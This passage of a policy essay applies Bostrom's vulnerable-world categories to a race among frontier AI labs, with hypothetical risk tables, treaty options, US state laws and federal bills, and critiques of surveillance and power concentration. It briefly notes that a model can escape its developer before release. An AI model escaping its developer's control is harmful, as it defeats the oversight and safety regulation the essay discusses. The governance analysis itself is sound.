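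The Type-2b label would also make some violations seem acceptable. If 5 per cent of a country's polluters break its rules, the country still gets most of the benefit of those rules. But in a race among five labs, even one violator is 20 per cent of the total, and if that lab's system could devastate civilization alone, the other four labs' compliance would not protect anyone from it.

Penalties after the fact are also limited because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a lab worth $1 trillion caused the $500 trillion loss in the earlier example, even a perfect liability law could make its owners pay only 1/500 of the cost. Liability is better suited to smaller disasters. If a swarm of AI agents did $300 billion of damage, the same company could in principle pay for all of it.

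### How the Type-2a label could mislead

Type-2a describes the race better, but its model is a conflict between states, and no government stood above a state like the Soviet Union to inspect it or order it to stop. Companies already answer to governments, so a regulator can inspect a lab and a court can order it to stop. National governments could therefore help, although someone who followed the Type-2a model too closely might conclude that only global governance could.

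Bostrom wants global institutions to be able to regulate development races. He also suggests starting with partial solutions where a black ball seems most likely, such as closer monitoring of biological laboratories. Domestic regulation of AI labs would be a similar first step.

Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help in Type-2a, because stronger policing gives more power to a dangerous state. His doubts don't transfer easily to companies, since government inspectors can restrain a dangerous company. They apply again if the government itself wants to race, because it could use its control over the labs to speed them up, as it might under a Manhattan Project for AI.

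### Two American labs, one European and two Chinese

A hypothetical race has five labs: two in the United States, one in the European Union and two in China. Each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing devastation if it races. Strict safety rules, including outside tests and a limit on speed, would reduce that chance to 0.5 per cent, so the total risk depends on which labs follow them.

| Labs that follow the rules | Total risk |
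|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| One American lab, voluntarily | 8.2% |
| Both American labs | 6.8% |
| Both American labs and the European lab | 5.4% |
| All five | 2.5% |

American law can settle the race between the two American labs. Congress could require both to admit inspectors and finish the same tests before a launch, so neither would lose customers to the other by complying. It could also let them discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. The European Union and China could regulate their own labs in the same way. In this example, separate American and European laws remove more than 40% of the risk without a treaty.

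Governments can also set conditions for selling foreign models in their markets. European rules could therefore influence American and Chinese labs, but would have little effect on a system that a foreign lab trained and used only on its own premises.

A treaty becomes necessary if governments won't restrain their own labs for fear that foreign labs will win. The states would need to agree on a common speed limit, ways to detect secret training, and what to do about a government that protects a lab that cheats. Without a treaty, the Chinese labs might respond to American and European restraint by taking bigger risks. If the chance of devastation from each Chinese lab rose from 2 to 4.2 per cent, the total chance would return to 9.6 per cent. But China might regulate its labs even without a treaty, since a disaster would harm its own people too.

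In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are fairly optimistic about a treaty. They argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, much like the "Trust" situation described earlier. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a state that tried to build it could provoke a pre-emptive attack, and would face a terrible threat if it lost control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state shouldn't treat its rival's choice as fixed, because cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, can influence whether the rival races.

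Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify a treaty because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and not integrated with the economy. This is doubtful for commercial labs, which can train a dangerous model on the same kind of chips that serve their customers. Inspectors might need to know both where the chips were and what they were doing.

The number of violators that an agreement can tolerate depends heavily on the classification:

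- **Type-2a:** none. If four labs follow the rules and one Chinese lab doesn't, the total risk is 3.9 per cent, and the violator is responsible for about half of it.
- **Type-2b:** any number that keeps the combined harm below the threshold. If the threshold were half of the actors, as in Bostrom's income example, two of the five labs could misbehave safely.
- **Few-actor category:** two, if devastation requires dangerous systems from at least three labs. American and European law would then be enough, because the two Chinese labs couldn't cause devastation by themselves. American law alone would not be enough, since the European lab could supply the third system. So could a thief who stole an American model.

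A regulator who wrongly chose either of the last two classifications would leave two labs free to take a 2 per cent risk each. One who wrongly chose Type-2a would insist on more compliance than necessary, which could delay an agreement for years, but wouldn't mistake a dangerous agreement for a safe one.

### Laws and bills aimed at a few developers

Three American states have passed laws that single out large frontier developers, and three major bills in Congress would go further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

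| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements | Does it limit racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | No, mainly disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | No, mainly disclosure |
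| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Not directly |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Pending | Independent evaluations and a federal power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Only if the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Pending | Independent evaluations and government approval before release | Yes, at the point of release |
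| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, a power to block models, liability for harm | Yes, including possible limits on growth in capabilities |

California and New York have set requirements for frontier AI developers (The Paypers), and Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws reflect the fact that a few developers matter most, but they let the companies set the pace of development. A lab that has to follow its own safety framework can still write a lenient one or loosen it later.

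The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic's annualized revenue in May was roughly $45 billion, so the maximum fine would equal about 12 minutes of its revenue.

Disclosure can still help labs that would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. But incident reports, like the hotline with China, reveal accidents rather than how fast a lab is moving. In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They asked for government-set standards and mandatory, independent audits.

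Federal proposals have changed quickly. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, focused on transparency, audits and incident reports, with requirements that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill was meant to set uniform national standards so that companies wouldn't face differing state rules.

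*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills under consideration in December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A licence removes the advantage of releasing a model before its tests are finished. But labs could still race to train more powerful models and use them internally, and a model can escape before its developer releases it.

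The SAFE AI Act deals with this problem more directly, because government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would achieve by law what the labs discussed in September, without a private agreement that might break antitrust law.

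The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the bill would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The plan is more practical because evaluators would have only a few companies to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a requirement to pass an assessment is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release.

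Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports on a separate bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, the prize in the race, instead of slowing the race. It would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The bill couldn't directly stop a lab in Beijing, so ending the race everywhere would still require an international agreement.

The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness may be its delay. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Bostrom warns that protection could be needed soon after a vulnerability becomes obvious, or even before. The White House has moved faster on a smaller measure. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to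 hire external safety auditors.

### Whether the label changes anything

A sceptic could object that classifying the race is pointless because every version of the problem calls for coordination. On this view, governments should get the labs to slow down however the race is classified.

Coordination can mean very different policies. Suppose a government can fund only one programme, either a 10 per cent tax on every use of AI or inspectors in five labs. If the race were Type-2b, the tax would make sense, just as a petrol tax discourages many small acts of pollution. If a single launch could cause a catastrophe, inspectors would be more useful, because the tax would leave the decision to launch with the labs' executives. The tax might still be the better remedy for a gradual loss of human influence, where millions of people and companies decide how much to rely on AI.

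The label also affects how strict enforcement must be. A tax authority can audit a small sample of taxpayers and rely on the fear of an audit to influence the rest, but an AI regulator that checked one launch in twenty would be accepting a serious risk from the other nineteen. A board member deciding whether to argue for a delay needs to know which label applies, because one lab's restraint makes a difference under Type-2a and the few-actor category but not under Type-2b.

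The objection is stronger against the choice between Type-2a and the few-actor category, which differ mainly in how many holdouts an agreement can tolerate. A regulator could work out that number without either label if they knew how many labs there were and whether one system could be enough to cause disaster. The labels are shorthand for those facts, and they do harm mainly when people borrow a remedy from nuclear weapons or climate change without checking that the facts match.

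### Remedies that concentrate power

Some critics think Bostrom's remedies could themselves be dangerous. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, write that his hypothesis shows how an uncritical approach to security may lead to surveillance of the whole planet and pre-emptive policing of individuals. They fear that protecting humanity could become the work of a "global security elite" within existing international hierarchies, and that a dominant group could present its own interests as everyone's.

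Bostrom accepts much of the danger, including that surveillance could help despots crush rebellions and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory suffice if one superpower became strong enough to impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. This is close to what Hobson and Corry fear. He does not say whether, overall, the protection would be worth the danger.

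The most extreme measure he describes, the "High-tech Panopticon", is mainly a response to Type-1. Everyone would wear a necklace with cameras and microphones, and officials would review anything that an AI system flagged as suspicious. At his illustrative price of $140 per person, monitoring 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Monitoring nine AI labs with fifty inspectors in each would take only 450 people and would not require cameras in anyone's home.

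Ćirković worries that expanded surveillance and policing could radicalize people, even when governments mean well, and so add to the number who want to destroy civilization. This is an argument for acting while only a few labs are dangerous, because if anybody could download a model capable of mass destruction, governments might try to monitor everyone who had a powerful computer.

But watching only a few labs doesn't remove the danger of concentrated power. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances. A government that merged its country's labs for safety could therefore give that power to very few people. An international treaty could create a similar problem. If it held back Chinese labs while an American lab finished first, it might reduce the risk of an accident, but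 many people outside the United States would reasonably doubt that it served all of humanity.

Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency measures against a threat can end when the threat passes, but there will always be possible risks. The SAFE AI Act contains powers of both kinds. Its emergency orders require a serious and immediate danger, whereas its limits on the growth of capabilities could last for as long as AI keeps improving. The power to limit growth is probably more useful against a race, so it also most needs court oversight, regular review and a clear legal limit.

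Bostrom suggests a safeguard called structured transparency. Each official would get only the information needed for a particular decision, and several independent parties would have to approve the system's use. Inspectors could, for example, learn whether a training run exceeded an agreed limit without seeing the model's weights or the company's business plans. An American and a Chinese agency might both have to approve a closer inspection. Bostrom sees no fundamental technical barrier to such a system but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice.
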